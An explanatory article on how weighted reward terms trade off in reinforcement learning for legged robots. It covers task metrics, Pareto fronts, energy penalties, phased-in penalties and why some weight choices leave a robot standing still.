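# How reward terms trade off in reinforcement learning, and what removing each one shows

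## Reward functions made of several terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts toward behaviour that scores well. Robots have learned to walk, run and handle objects this way, and developers use related methods to train language models.

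The reward is a single number, but it usually has to reflect several aims. An engineer who wants a robot to walk also wants it to stay upright, avoid straining its motors and not bump into things. Engineers usually score each aim separately and add up the scores. Training then depends only on the total, so a gain on one aim can offset a loss on another, and it is rarely clear from the formula alone which terms matter. To find out, researchers often retrain the robot with one term removed and look at what changes.

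### Agents, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each time step, the environment is in some *state*, and the agent picks an *action*. It picks the action using its *policy*, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines as a mapping from states to actions.

In robotics the policy is usually a neural network. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CARO*, trained one to control a four-legged robot about as tall as a dog. Its inputs include the angles and speeds of the joints, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the velocity the operator asked for. It outputs a small adjustment to the target position of each of the twelve joints, and a simple controller turns these targets into motor torques. On the real robot, the network runs 50 times a second.

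After each action the environment returns a *reward*, a single real number. The agent's goal is a high total over time, known as the *return*. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard formula, which in simplified notation reads:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Discounting makes a reward now worth more than the same reward later, and it keeps an endless sum finite if the rewards are bounded. A typical γ is 0.99, which *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used for a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. The robot's controller runs at 50 steps a second, so a reward two seconds away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 15 seconds away counts for about one two-thousandth.

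Training starts from a network that produces more or less random movements. The algorithm runs many simulated copies of the robot, compares the returns that follow different actions, and adjusts the network to make the better actions more likely. Yang and colleagues repeated this cycle 8,000 times for each policy, which took about four hours on a laptop with a good graphics card.

### The weighted sum

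Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, describe the common way of building the reward for a walking robot:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The subscripts in this formula number the components of the reward at one time step. Each rᵢ is a *reward term*, which scores one aspect of behaviour, and each wᵢ is its *weight*. A term with a negative weight is a penalty. Reward functions for tasks other than walking can also take this form, including when a language model writes them. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write reward functions as computer code. One of them, for a robot hand turning an object, adds 0.5 times a rotation score to 0.3 times a distance score, then subtracts 0.2 times a penalty on spinning.

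Yang and colleagues' reward for their walking robot has fourteen terms:

| Term | Raw value at each time step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-velocity tracking | exp(−error²/σ), for horizontal velocity | 1.0 |
| Yaw-rate tracking | exp(−error²/σ), for turning speed | 0.5 |
| Vertical velocity | squared up-and-down speed of the body | −2.0 |
| Roll and pitch rate | squared speed of rocking | −0.05 |
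| Base orientation | squared tilt of the body | −0.2 |
| Base height | squared distance from a height of 0.36 m | −1.0 |
| Torque | sum of squared joint torques | −0.00001 |
| Joint acceleration | sum of squared joint accelerations | −0.00000025 |
| Action rate | squared change in the network's output | −0.01 |
| Collision | number of contacts above a force threshold | −1.0 |
| Joint position limit | distance by which joints overrun their limits | −10.0 |
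| Foot air time | swing time minus 0.5 s, scored at landing | 1.0 |
| Standstill | distance of certain joints from their default angles | −0.05 |
| Foot slip | speed of feet that are touching the ground | −0.05 |

The two tracking rows reward the robot for following commands. Each squares the gap between the commanded and actual velocity and passes it through an exponential, so that perfect tracking scores 1 and a large error scores close to 0. The constant σ (sigma) sets how quickly the score falls as the error grows. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.25 as the starting value of σ for a similar robot. At that value, an error of 0.1 metres per second scores 0.96, an error of 0.5 scores 0.37, and an error of 1 scores 0.02.

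Ha and colleagues explain that designers prefer bounded functions because they keep training stable. The exponential stays between 0 and 1, whereas a squared-error penalty has no upper limit, and a robot tumbling about early in training could make it large enough to outweigh every other term. The drawback of the exponential is that it is almost flat far from the target. An error of 3 metres per second scores practically the same as an error of 2, so the term gives the algorithm little indication of which is better.

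The torque row penalizes large motor torques. If each of the twelve motors exerts 10 newton-metres, the squared torques add up to 1,200, and the weight of 0.00001 reduces that to a penalty of 0.012. The weights in the last column can't be used on their own to rank the terms, because the torque weight and the tracking weight of 1.0 multiply quantities of very different size. Torque is also only a rough stand-in for energy, since a motor can exert torque without moving. Zhong and colleagues add a separate penalty based on power, which is torque times joint speed.

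The action-rate term penalises jitter. A policy that flips its commands back and forth 50 times a second may walk well in a simulator but shake a real machine. The penalty is not always enough. Yang and colleagues found that they also had to feed the policy its five most recent observations, instead of one, to reduce vibration on the physical robot.

The body-tilt term squares the sideways component of gravity as measured from the robot's body, which is zero when the body is level and grows as it tips. In Yang and colleagues' table, the penalty is 0.006 for a tilt of 10 degrees and 0.05 for a tilt of 30 degrees, both small next to the 1.0 available for good tracking. Zhong and colleagues also weight velocity tracking at 1.0, but they set the equivalent tilt weight at −5.0 in their first stage of training, which makes the penalty 25 times as large. Their robot will carry an arm that raises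 its centre of mass, and their term measures departure from a desired posture, which need not be level.

The collision row counts unwanted contacts. Each one subtracts 1.0 from the reward per time step, as much as perfect linear tracking adds, so a robot that drags a shin along the ground loses most of the reward it gains by moving.

The terms in most of the remaining rows discourage bouncing, rocking, sagging, skidding and overextended joints. Foot air time instead adds reward for swings longer than half a second and subtracts it for shorter ones, which discourages a rapid shuffle. A term that helps in one setting can hinder in another. Wu and colleagues start with the same −2.0 on vertical velocity but gradually reduce it to zero once the robot walks stably, because rough terrain pushes the body up and down.

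Designing these reward functions involves a good deal of guesswork. Ha and colleagues report no general set of rules for defining the components. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the resulting rewards are suboptimal.

### The training reward and the task metric

Yang and colleagues judged the finished robot mainly by a measure that is not among the fourteen rows. They counted a trial as a success if the robot covered 10 metres within 15 seconds without falling, and they reported the share of successes across five terrains and five body weights. A measure like this is a *task metric*, which the designer uses to judge the trained policy and keeps separate from the reward used in training.

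A policy can earn more reward and still succeed less often. Yang and colleagues compared their method, which gives the policy an extra signal about unexpected loads on the joints, with an older one called RMA. They trained both on the same fourteen reward terms. In the tests, RMA earned about 1% more reward per step but succeeded in 81.7% of trials, against 87.1% for the new method (the figure in the paper's results table; its text gives 88.6%). At three times the normal body weight, RMA succeeded in 36.4% of trials and the new method in 64.5%. The difference in reward is too small to support a strong conclusion, especially with only one trained policy per method, but a designer who looked only at reward would have judged the two methods equal. Wu and colleagues found that high training rewards often fail to guarantee physical stability, so they built a separate test suite in a second simulator.

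Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, drew the distinction in general terms. They separated the reward that an agent learns from and the *fitness* by which its designer judges it, and asked which reward leads to the highest fitness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) writes this *reward design problem* as a formula, here slightly simplified:

R* = arg max over R of E[F(A(R))]

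R is a candidate reward function. A is the whole training procedure, so A(R) is the policy that results from training on R. F scores that policy on the task. E takes the average score, since training and testing both involve chance, and R* is the candidate with the highest average. Because F scores only the behaviour that a reward function produces, the best reward function for a task can look nothing like the task.

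Singh and colleagues showed that adding a term that is not part of the designer's measure of success can improve that measure, within a narrow range of weights. They simulated an agent on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for every time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn under each for 75,000 steps. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one included a penalty for thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1, and some rewards that made quenched thirst too attractive led the agent to drink enough but eat too little.

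F is also written by a person, and it too can fail to capture what that person wants. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 policies trained on tasks for simulated humanoids scored above 75% on the benchmark's measure, but human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural.

### Why designers add terms

Training directly on the task metric is often hard because the metric is *sparse*, meaning that it gives no information until the task is done. Suppose a robot earns 1 for finishing a course and 0 otherwise. An untrained policy falls over within moments, so it keeps scoring 0, and the algorithm has no better attempt to learn from. Discounting makes this worse, because a reward 15 seconds away is worth almost nothing at the start.

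*Dense* terms score every time step. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the example of a robot arm that has to lift a cube and hold it for two seconds. The task metric is the share of successful holds, but the reward adds separate terms for reaching the cube, lifting it and keeping it up. An arm that only moves closer to the cube scores better than one that waves about, and the algorithm can learn from that difference. The same paper warns that added terms can speed up learning while pulling the policy away from what the designer wanted.

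Other terms have little to do with guidance. Penalties on torque and jerky commands, for example, protect hardware, and a robot might complete just as many simulated courses without them.

In an *ablation*, researchers remove one part of a system, train it again and compare the result with the full version. To ablate a reward term, they delete it, train a new policy on the remaining terms and measure how the task metric changes.

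### A running example

A simpler robot than Yang and colleagues' makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It has four legs and must cross a 20-metre course with low obstacles in 30 seconds without falling. The task metric is the share of courses it completes. Its four reward terms are positive for speed and uprightness and negative for energy use and collisions. Uprightness is 1 when the body is level and 0 when it lies on its side. The table compares two gaits the robot might learn. All the numbers are illustrative.

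| Illustrative values, average per time step | Weight | Brisk gait | Careful gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (metres per second) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Uprightness (0 to 1) | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Power (watts) | −0.001 | 300 | 150 |
| Collisions | −1.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| **Total reward** | | **1.35** | **1.13** |
| **Courses completed (task metric)** | | **70%** | **85%** |

For the brisk gait the sum is 1.2 + 0.47 − 0.30 − 0.02 = 1.35. For the careful one it is 0.8 + 0.49 − 0.15 − 0.01 = 1.13. Training on this reward favours the brisk gait, although the robot would finish more courses with the careful one.

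## Why speed, stability, energy use and safety conflict

The brisk and careful gaits in the running example are invented, but real robots face similar trade-offs because speed, stability, energy use and safety all depend on the same motors, the same legs and the same fraction of a second to react.

### Physical causes

Moving faster takes more power, because a faster gait usually needs both higher torques and higher joint speeds. Motors also lose energy as heat, roughly in proportion to the square of the torque. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a model of this loss fitted to a small four-legged robot. In that model, a motionless joint wastes about 0.2 watts while holding 1 newton-metre and about 0.8 watts while holding 2. A foot also loses most of its kinetic energy when it hits the ground, and that energy grows with the square of the foot's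 speed.

Engineers compare gaits by their *cost of transport*, which is power divided by the product of weight and speed. It measures energy per metre, adjusted for the robot's weight. Issa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, measured it for a simulated Go1, a small four-legged robot. With their controller, the cost was 0.76 at speeds below 0.5 metres per second, 0.38 between 1.0 and 1.5, and 0.50 between 2.0 and 2.5. A very slow robot also wastes energy because it covers so little ground with each step, so speed and energy per metre conflict only above the most economical speed. In *16 Ways to Gallop* (2025), which compares galloping patterns on a simulated four-legged model, the cost rises with speed in every pattern.

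Speed also makes it harder to stay upright. A robot recovers from a trip by putting a foot where it can catch the falling body. The faster the robot is going, the further ahead that foot has to land and the less time the leg has to get there. Issa and colleagues ran 500 simulated trials for each combination of terrain and speed range. On rough ground, the robot did not fall at speeds below 1.5 metres per second and fell three times between 1.5 and 2.0. But on slopes, it fell 12 times at the lowest speeds and three times at all higher speeds combined. The researchers suggest that a slow robot has less momentum and stands longer on each set of feet, which limits how it can respond when it is pushed off balance.

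Preparing a robot for unexpected conditions can also reduce its performance. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained the four-legged robot Minitaur in simulation, with a reward for distance and a penalty for energy. They trained some policies on a single simulated body and others on bodies whose mass, friction and motor strength varied at random. The policies trained on varied bodies learned more cautious gaits. They scored lower on average, but their scores varied less when conditions changed.

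Safety limits speed mainly because a faster robot needs more distance to stop. A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres to stop from 1 metre per second and a full metre to stop from 2. It can keep farther from obstacles or slow down near them, but either way the trip takes longer. The robot's joints also limit its speed. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), the robot ANYmal reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% above its previous record, and hit both its maximum torque and its maximum joint speed. Designers sometimes penalise speed directly. *GeCCo* (2025), a controller for walking and handling objects with the legs, penalises foot speeds above 1.75 metres per second when walking, because its task reward could encourage hasty movements. Designers can also treat such limits as constraints, outside the weighted sum.

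Smoothness conflicts with quick recovery. Because the action-rate penalty is squared, a correction made all at once incurs ten times the penalty of the same correction spread evenly over ten steps. At 50 steps a second, spreading it out takes a fifth of a second, which may be too slow for a stumbling robot. Limits on joint speed have a similar effect. ANYmal also learned to get up after a fall, and its success rate reached 100% only after the researchers relaxed those limits.

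### Dominance and the Pareto front

Some gaits are worse than others, and choosing between them involves no trade-off. One outcome *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes that no other available outcome dominates. From a point on the front, improving one objective means worsening another.

Tan and colleagues measured four gaits on the real Minitaur, two handcrafted by experts and two learned. The last column is calculated from the other two.

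| Gait | Speed (m/s) | Mechanical power (W) | Energy per metre (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot, handcrafted | 0.56 | 93 | 166 |
| Trot, learned | 0.60 | 72 | 120 |
| Gallop, handcrafted | 1.21 | 290 | 240 |
| Gallop, learned | 1.18 | 189 | 160 |

The learned trot is faster than the handcrafted trot and uses less power, so the handcrafted trot is not on the Pareto front. The other three gaits are. The handcrafted gallop is on the front only because it is 0.03 metres per second faster than the learned gallop, though it uses about 100 watts more. A speed difference that small could easily be measurement error.

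Whether speed and energy use conflict also depends on how energy is measured. The learned gallop is faster than the handcrafted trot but draws twice the power, so neither gait is better on both speed and power. However, the gallop uses less energy per metre, so it is better on both speed and energy when energy is measured that way.

With only four gaits, the front has just a few points. To trace more of it, researchers train many policies with different weights, or search directly for good combinations. *Embodied intelligence solves the centipede's dilemma* (2026) uses the second method on a model of centipede-like movement, with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and varies the better ones. The researchers found a separate front for each fixed wavelength of the wave that drives the body, and these fronts had much the same shape once rescaled.

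In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots with weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 on the energy term. They used total motor torque as a stand-in for energy and plotted task reward against it. For a dog-like robot learning to run, the three smallest weights gave similar task rewards at different levels of torque. At 0.1 the robot crawled instead of running, although the same weight worked well when the task was to walk.

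### Conflicts that arise during learning

A plot like this can make a conflict look worse than it is, because it shows only the policies that training found. Peri and colleagues also tried a method that removes the part of each energy-saving update that would change the task reward. On four of six tasks in one benchmark, it reached combinations of reward and torque beyond the front they had found by varying the weight, so the robot had been capable of better combinations than that front showed.

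Two different problems can look like the same conflict between objectives. The objectives may have different best policies, as when top speed and lowest power require different gaits. Or a single policy may satisfy both objectives well, but one of them makes that policy harder for the robot to learn.

The best-known example of this conflict is a robot that learns to stand still. In the running example, suppose the robot's first clumsy steps average 0.3 metres per second, with an uprightness of 0.8, 500 watts of power and 0.3 collisions per step. They score 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.1. Standing still scores 0.5, all from uprightness. The brisk gait would score 1.35, but to learn it the robot has to pass through movements that score worse than standing still.

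The Solo12 researchers found that their robot could learn to ignore its speed commands and stand still, which reduced several penalties at once. The tracking reward did little to discourage this because, under their formula, a robot told to walk at 0.5 metres per second still collects 78% of that reward by standing still. They adopted a fix from the ANYmal work and multiplied all the penalties by a factor that starts at zero and slowly rises to one. In the running example, the clumsy steps would then score 0.7 at the start of training, more than standing still.

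Phasing in penalties has become common. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) phases them in for many robot designs and reports that training becomes less sensitive to the exact weights. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) tests the underlying idea on a wheeled or similar mobile robot that has to reach a goal.

 Adding any of the constraint terms to the initial reward lowered the success rate, averaged over four training runs per version.

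In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a separate policy for each speed and got a walk, a trot and a bounce. A single policy trained for all speeds learned only the walk and the trot, and it trotted inefficiently at high speed. When they had a single policy imitate the three single-speed policies early in training, it learned all three gaits, so a good policy for every speed existed that ordinary training had not found.

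Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025), in *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, describe similar interference between standing, walking and running. A reward for brief foot contact helps a robot run but makes no sense when it should stand still, so they switch on only the terms that suit the current gait.

Penalties can also be heavy enough to make a robot stop moving permanently. In *DeepTransition*, Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2023) trained 27 policies to take a simulated four-legged robot across a series of gaps. They tried every combination of low, medium and high weights on three aims: avoiding falls, a low cost of transport and low peak forces on the feet. The low weight was about 1% of the high weight, and the medium weight was about 50%.

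Fourteen of the 27 policies never moved. Eight had a low weight on avoiding falls and a medium or high weight on at least one of the other two aims, and the other six had a high weight on cost of transport. With all three weights low, the robot walked up to the first gap and stopped. With a high weight on avoiding falls and low weights on the other two aims, it crossed all 2,400 gaps in the test, the best result. Each combination was trained only once, so any single result could be luck, but the failure of 14 policies to move is a clear pattern. Shafiee and colleagues did not phase in the penalties, and some of the 14 might have learned to move if they had.

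The successful robots gained stability but used more effort. In a separate experiment, the robot switched from a trot to a pronk, a jump off all four feet, at the gaps. Its strides became more regular, but its cost of transport rose from 0.84 to 0.93 and its peak foot forces increased.

### Where the aims agree

A robot can improve on several aims at once when it is not yet on the Pareto front. ANYmal's learned controller, for example, followed speed commands more accurately than the best earlier controller on the same robot, with an average error of 0.14 metres per second against 0.23, and used 20% less mechanical power.

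An energy penalty often makes movement smoother as well as more efficient. Fu and colleagues used a short reward with terms for following the target speed, saving energy and staying up. As energy use fell during training, so did torque, foot slip, joint speed and abrupt changes in torque, though the reward penalized none of these directly. This pattern alone does not prove that using less energy caused the other improvements, since a robot that is learning to walk improves in many ways. But when the researchers removed the energy term, every policy made the robot tap its feet rapidly against the ground, a motion that could burn out real motors.

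Peri and colleagues saw something similar on a real Go2, another small four-legged robot. Without an energy penalty, the policy made large, unsafe jumps and failed to cover 12 feet, while policies with an energy objective walked the distance. In simulation, saving energy even helped a humanoid learn to walk and run with less practice. *ECO* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, notes that lower energy use also protects hardware by helping to keep motors from overheating.

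Reducing torque can conflict with moving naturally. In early experiments without a reward for natural-looking movement, Peri and colleagues got one policy that raised the body as high as possible to reduce torque and then took short, rapid steps. Another walked on two legs and dragged the other two.

### One energy weight for many speeds

Whether an energy penalty helps or stops the robot depends on its weight, and Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, found that the right weight depends on speed. Their reward includes a score of up to 1 for following the commanded speed, plus a weight α (alpha) times an energy score:

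energy score = exp(−P/σ)

P is the total power of the joints, and σ is a constant, set to 800 for ANYmal. The researchers trained policies at 16 speeds from 0.5 to 2.0 metres per second, with 11 values of α at each speed. The robot stayed put when α was too large, and walked inefficiently and unnaturally when it was too small. The largest α that still gave accurate tracking fell as the speed rose.

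A motionless robot uses no power and gets the full energy score of 1. Suppose, for illustration, that a slow walk takes 200 watts and a run takes 800. Walking lowers the energy score to 0.78. If α is the weight on that score, the robot loses 0.22α in energy reward and gains about 0.95 in tracking reward, so walking gives a higher total than standing still as long as α is below about 4.3. Running loses 0.63α, so it gives a higher total than standing still only if α is below about 1.5. With an α of 3, the robot would walk when told to walk but stand still when told to run.

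Liang and colleagues first let α vary with the commanded speed, using a curve fitted to their trial runs. The final version of their method keeps α fixed and instead divides power by the robot's motion. Issa and colleagues, who adapted the idea, use an energy score that in simplified form reads:

energy score = exp(−P / (a|v| + b|ω|))

Here v is forward speed, ω is turning speed, and a and b are constants. A robot that uses twice the power to go twice as fast keeps the same score, while one that uses power without going anywhere scores close to zero.

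Liang and colleagues tested this version on a Go1 robot with the energy weight α set to 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. With no energy term, the robot tended to bounce on rough slopes. At 1.0 it trotted, and it followed a circle of 2 metres' radius more closely because it wasted less movement. Dividing by motion lets one weight cover a wider range of speeds, but a weight of 1.5 was still large enough to stop the robot when the commanded speed went above 1.9 metres per second.

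Later tests by Issa and colleagues found other limits. On a simulated Go1, a policy trained this way with α at 1.0 had a lower cost of transport than their own controller below 0.5 metres per second (0.57 against 0.76), but a much higher one above 2.0 metres per second (0.83 against 0.50). With α at only 0.5, the larger AlienGo crouched and could not generate enough torque to hold itself up.

Tan and colleagues had reported a very different experience with Minitaur. Their reward was the distance covered minus 0.008 times the energy used, and they did not tune the 0.008 because learning worked with "a wide range" of values. They published no results for other weights, so it is hard to know how wide the range was.

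The difference most likely arose because Minitaur had no commanded speed to follow. It earned reward for every metre, so a heavier energy penalty could slow its gait without stopping it. Liang and colleagues' Go1, commanded to run at 2 metres per second, earned only 2% of its speed-tracking reward at 1 metre per second, so slowing down was hardly better than standing still.

Fu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They used the same energy weight at 0.375, 0.9 and 1.5 metres per second, and the robot learned to move efficiently at all three speeds. Before the energy penalty, their reward for moving at the target speed exceeds the reward for standing still by 20 times that speed. This difference grows from 7.5 at the lowest speed to 30 at the highest, so it can offset the larger energy penalty for running. They also trained a separate policy for each speed, which made the task easier.

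For Minitaur's trot, but not its gallop, the designers also supplied a rhythm for the legs and let the policy adjust it only slightly, so the robot could not easily learn to stand still.

Another possibility is that 0.008 was a light penalty for that robot, like the small weights that did not impair Peri and colleagues' running dog, although the hardware measurements suggest otherwise. At 189 watts, the learned gallop would lose 1.5 per second to the energy penalty and gain only 1.18 for distance, so standing still would have scored better. But training took place in simulation, where the gallop may have used less power. Without the simulated power figures, the size of the penalty during training remains uncertain.

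## How weights in a sum settle the trade-off

Tan and colleagues' reward for Minitaur penalized energy use with a weight of 0.008, so each joule cancelled the reward for 8 millimetres of travel. In any weighted sum, the ratio between two weights determines how much of one quantity offsets a given amount of the other. Only these ratios affect which policy scores best, because multiplying every weight by ten multiplies every policy's total by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged.

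### Four policies and one weight

Suppose a robot can learn only four policies, and its reward is

J = speed − w × energy

The table gives each policy's score at four values of w, with the highest score in bold.

| Policy | Speed | Energy | w = 0.1 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.75 | w = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | **0.25** | −0.2 |
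| Middle | 1.5 | 2 | 1.3 | **0.7** | 0 | −0.9 |
| Fast | 2 | 4 | **1.6** | 0.4 | −1.0 | −2.8 |

Going from the middle policy to the fast one adds 0.5 to speed and 2 to energy, which raises the score only if the energy weight w is below 0.25. Going from slow to middle adds 0.5 to speed and 1 to energy, which raises the score only if w is below 0.5. Walking slowly scores higher than standing still only if w is below 1. The fast policy therefore scores highest when w is below 0.25, the middle one when w is between 0.25 and 0.5, the slow one when w is between 0.5 and 1, and standing still when w is above 1.

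Raising w from 0.24 to 0.26 halves the energy use, but raising it further to 0.49 changes nothing. Real robots can choose among many more gaits, so the jumps are often smaller, but outcomes still don't change in proportion to the weights. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) give the example of an engineer who wants a power system to produce twice as much, which doubling the weight on output won't necessarily achieve.

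They call the usual practice of adjusting weights until the behaviour looks acceptable "semi-blind", because the designer never sees the alternatives. In one case they describe, researchers used a single reward to train a controller to engage a clutch quickly and smoothly, and got acceptable results. A later study tried several ways of combining speed and smoothness and found better controllers.

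In the running example, the brisk gait outscores the careful one by 0.22, although it finishes fewer courses. It uses 150 watts more, but at a weight of 0.001 per watt this lowers its score by only 0.15. The careful gait scores highest once that weight is above about 0.0025, but above about 0.0052 standing still scores higher than both, so the designer has to choose a weight from a range whose top is only about twice its bottom. Raising the collision weight would also favour the careful gait, but that weight would have to rise from 1 to about 23, because the two gaits differ by only 0.01 collisions per step.

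### Checking the price

Weights that look reasonable in a table can imply an absurd trade-off in ordinary units. If a driving reward adds 1 per kilometre and subtracts 100 per collision, a car that crashes every 200 kilometres scores higher than a parked one. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated the crash rate at which driving and parking score the same for nine published reward functions, one of them for a racing game. In seven, a drive that ended in a crash halfway to its destination scored higher than parking. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds scored higher than a parked one.

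A low collision penalty is useful early in training, because a high one can teach the agent to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest gradually raising the penalty to its full value as the agent's driving improves.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose finding the weights by asking someone to compare outcomes. In the four-policy example, if the person prefers the middle policy to the fast one, w must be above 0.25, and if they prefer it to the slow one, w must be below 0.5. The method generates pairs of outcomes so that each answer rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. Weights found this way describe what the person wants, but a robot may still fail to learn with them.

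### Policies that no weight selects

Now suppose the middle policy reaches a speed of only 1.2, still with an energy use of 2. It remains on the Pareto front, since the slow policy is slower and the fast one uses more energy. But it outscores the slow policy only if w is below 0.2, and the fast policy only if w is above 0.4. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the best policy switches straight from fast to slow as w rises past one-third.

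The reason is easier to see on a graph with energy on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical axis. Policies with equal scores lie on a straight line with slope w, and the best policy is the last one the line touches as it moves up. The line through the slow and fast policies passes through a speed of 1.33 at an energy of 2. A middle policy with a speed of 1.5 at that energy lies above this line, so it is the best policy for some values of w. If its speed is 1.2, it lies below the line, and either the slow or the fast policy scores higher whatever the value of w.

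Mathematicians call a front with a dent like this *non-convex*. *Linear scalarization*, which adds up weighted objectives, can't reach the policies inside the dent. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, notes that such methods can miss balanced solutions and that a small change in weights can greatly change the policy, as it does here at one-third.

Mixing policies can avoid this problem. Suppose the robot picks a policy at random before each run, choosing the slow one two-thirds of the time and the fast one one-third. Its average speed is 1.33 and its average energy use is 2, so the mixture beats the policy in the dent. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, proved a general version of this for tasks with a finite number of states, actions and steps. If policies may choose actions at random, the achievable averages form a shape without dents, and every policy on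 the Pareto front is best for some set of positive weights. This isn't guaranteed when policies must be deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same situation.

A mixture is useful only if the designer cares about averages. A robot whose battery holds 3 units of energy would run out on the mixture's fast runs, which make up a third of the total, but it would finish every run with the policy in the dent. Hayes and colleagues make a similar distinction for a commuter, who might want to balance cost and comfort over many journeys or within each one.

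Weights also give poor control over which mixture the robot learns. At w = 1/3, the slow policy, the fast policy and every mixture of the two score two-thirds, so training could produce any of them. Qiu and colleagues recommend a nonlinear rule for this reason.

### Effective contribution

The four-policy example measures speed and energy on similar scales. In a real reward function, the raw values can differ by factors of millions, so it is fairer to compare terms by their *effective contribution*, the weight multiplied by the typical size of the raw value.

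For example, Zhong and colleagues calculate joint acceleration by dividing the change in a joint's speed by the simulation's time step, and then square it. Suppose each of a robot's twelve joints changes speed by 2 radians per second within a 0.005-second step. Each joint's acceleration is 400 radians per second squared, and the twelve squares add up to 1.92 million. Multiplying that by Yang and colleagues' weight of 0.00000025 gives a penalty of 0.48, almost half the reward for perfect velocity tracking.

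The weight on body tilt is 800,000 times as large as the other term's weight, but the raw tilt value can't exceed 1, so tilt can never subtract more than 0.2 from the reward per step. A tilt of 10 degrees subtracts 0.006, and in this example the term with the smaller weight contributes 80 times as much.

The result also depends on details that a table of weights may leave out. If the joints took 0.02 seconds to make the same change in speed, and the program measured acceleration over that interval, the penalty would fall from 0.48 to 0.03. It also matters whether the penalty adds up the joints' squared accelerations or averages them. *MPC-Injection* (2026) uses a weight of 0.0000003 on the sum for a four-legged robot. *Shape Your Body* (2026) uses 0.000005, which looks much larger, but it averages over the joints to keep the scale consistent across robots. For a robot with twelve joints,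 that is equivalent to about 0.0000004 on the sum.

A term's contribution also changes during training. Acceleration penalties shrink as the robot learns to move smoothly, and a penalty for overextended joints contributes nothing once the joints stay within their limits, no matter how large its weight is.

Changing a weight a good deal often has little effect. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) tested different weights in simulations of people reaching for and tracking targets. Effort weights of 2 or more tended to reduce success, depending on how the researchers modelled effort, while weights below 0.2 sometimes left the simulated arm stuck in poor movement patterns. A low bonus for completing the task reduced success in a choice-reaction task, and a very high one could slow learning.

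### Exponential scores

The exponential reward for velocity tracking does not trade off against the other terms at a fixed rate. It is steep only at moderate errors, so the reward lost by slowing down depends on how far the robot already is from the commanded speed.

Suppose a robot should walk at 1 metre per second, its tracking weight is 1, σ is 0.25, and slowing down by 1 metre per second reduces its energy penalty by k. The speed with the highest total reward is 0.94 metres per second if k is 0.5 and 0.87 if k is 1.0, but zero if k is 1.1. Once the robot has lost most of its tracking reward, slowing down further loses almost no more and still reduces the energy penalty. No value of k makes half speed the best choice, so the exponential creates its own dent in the trade-off curve.

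The constant σ therefore needs to be chosen as carefully as the weight. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) lists both for its tracking terms, with scales ranging from 0.0005 to 0.75. The definition of σ also varies between papers. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) sets σ to 0.5 but divides by its square, which gives the same curve as dividing by 0.25.

### Alive bonuses and early termination

Some designers add an *alive bonus*, a fixed reward for every step on which the robot has not fallen. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) gives a simulated one-legged robot a reward of 1 per step as long as its height and lean stay within set limits. The episode ends if the robot goes outside those limits.

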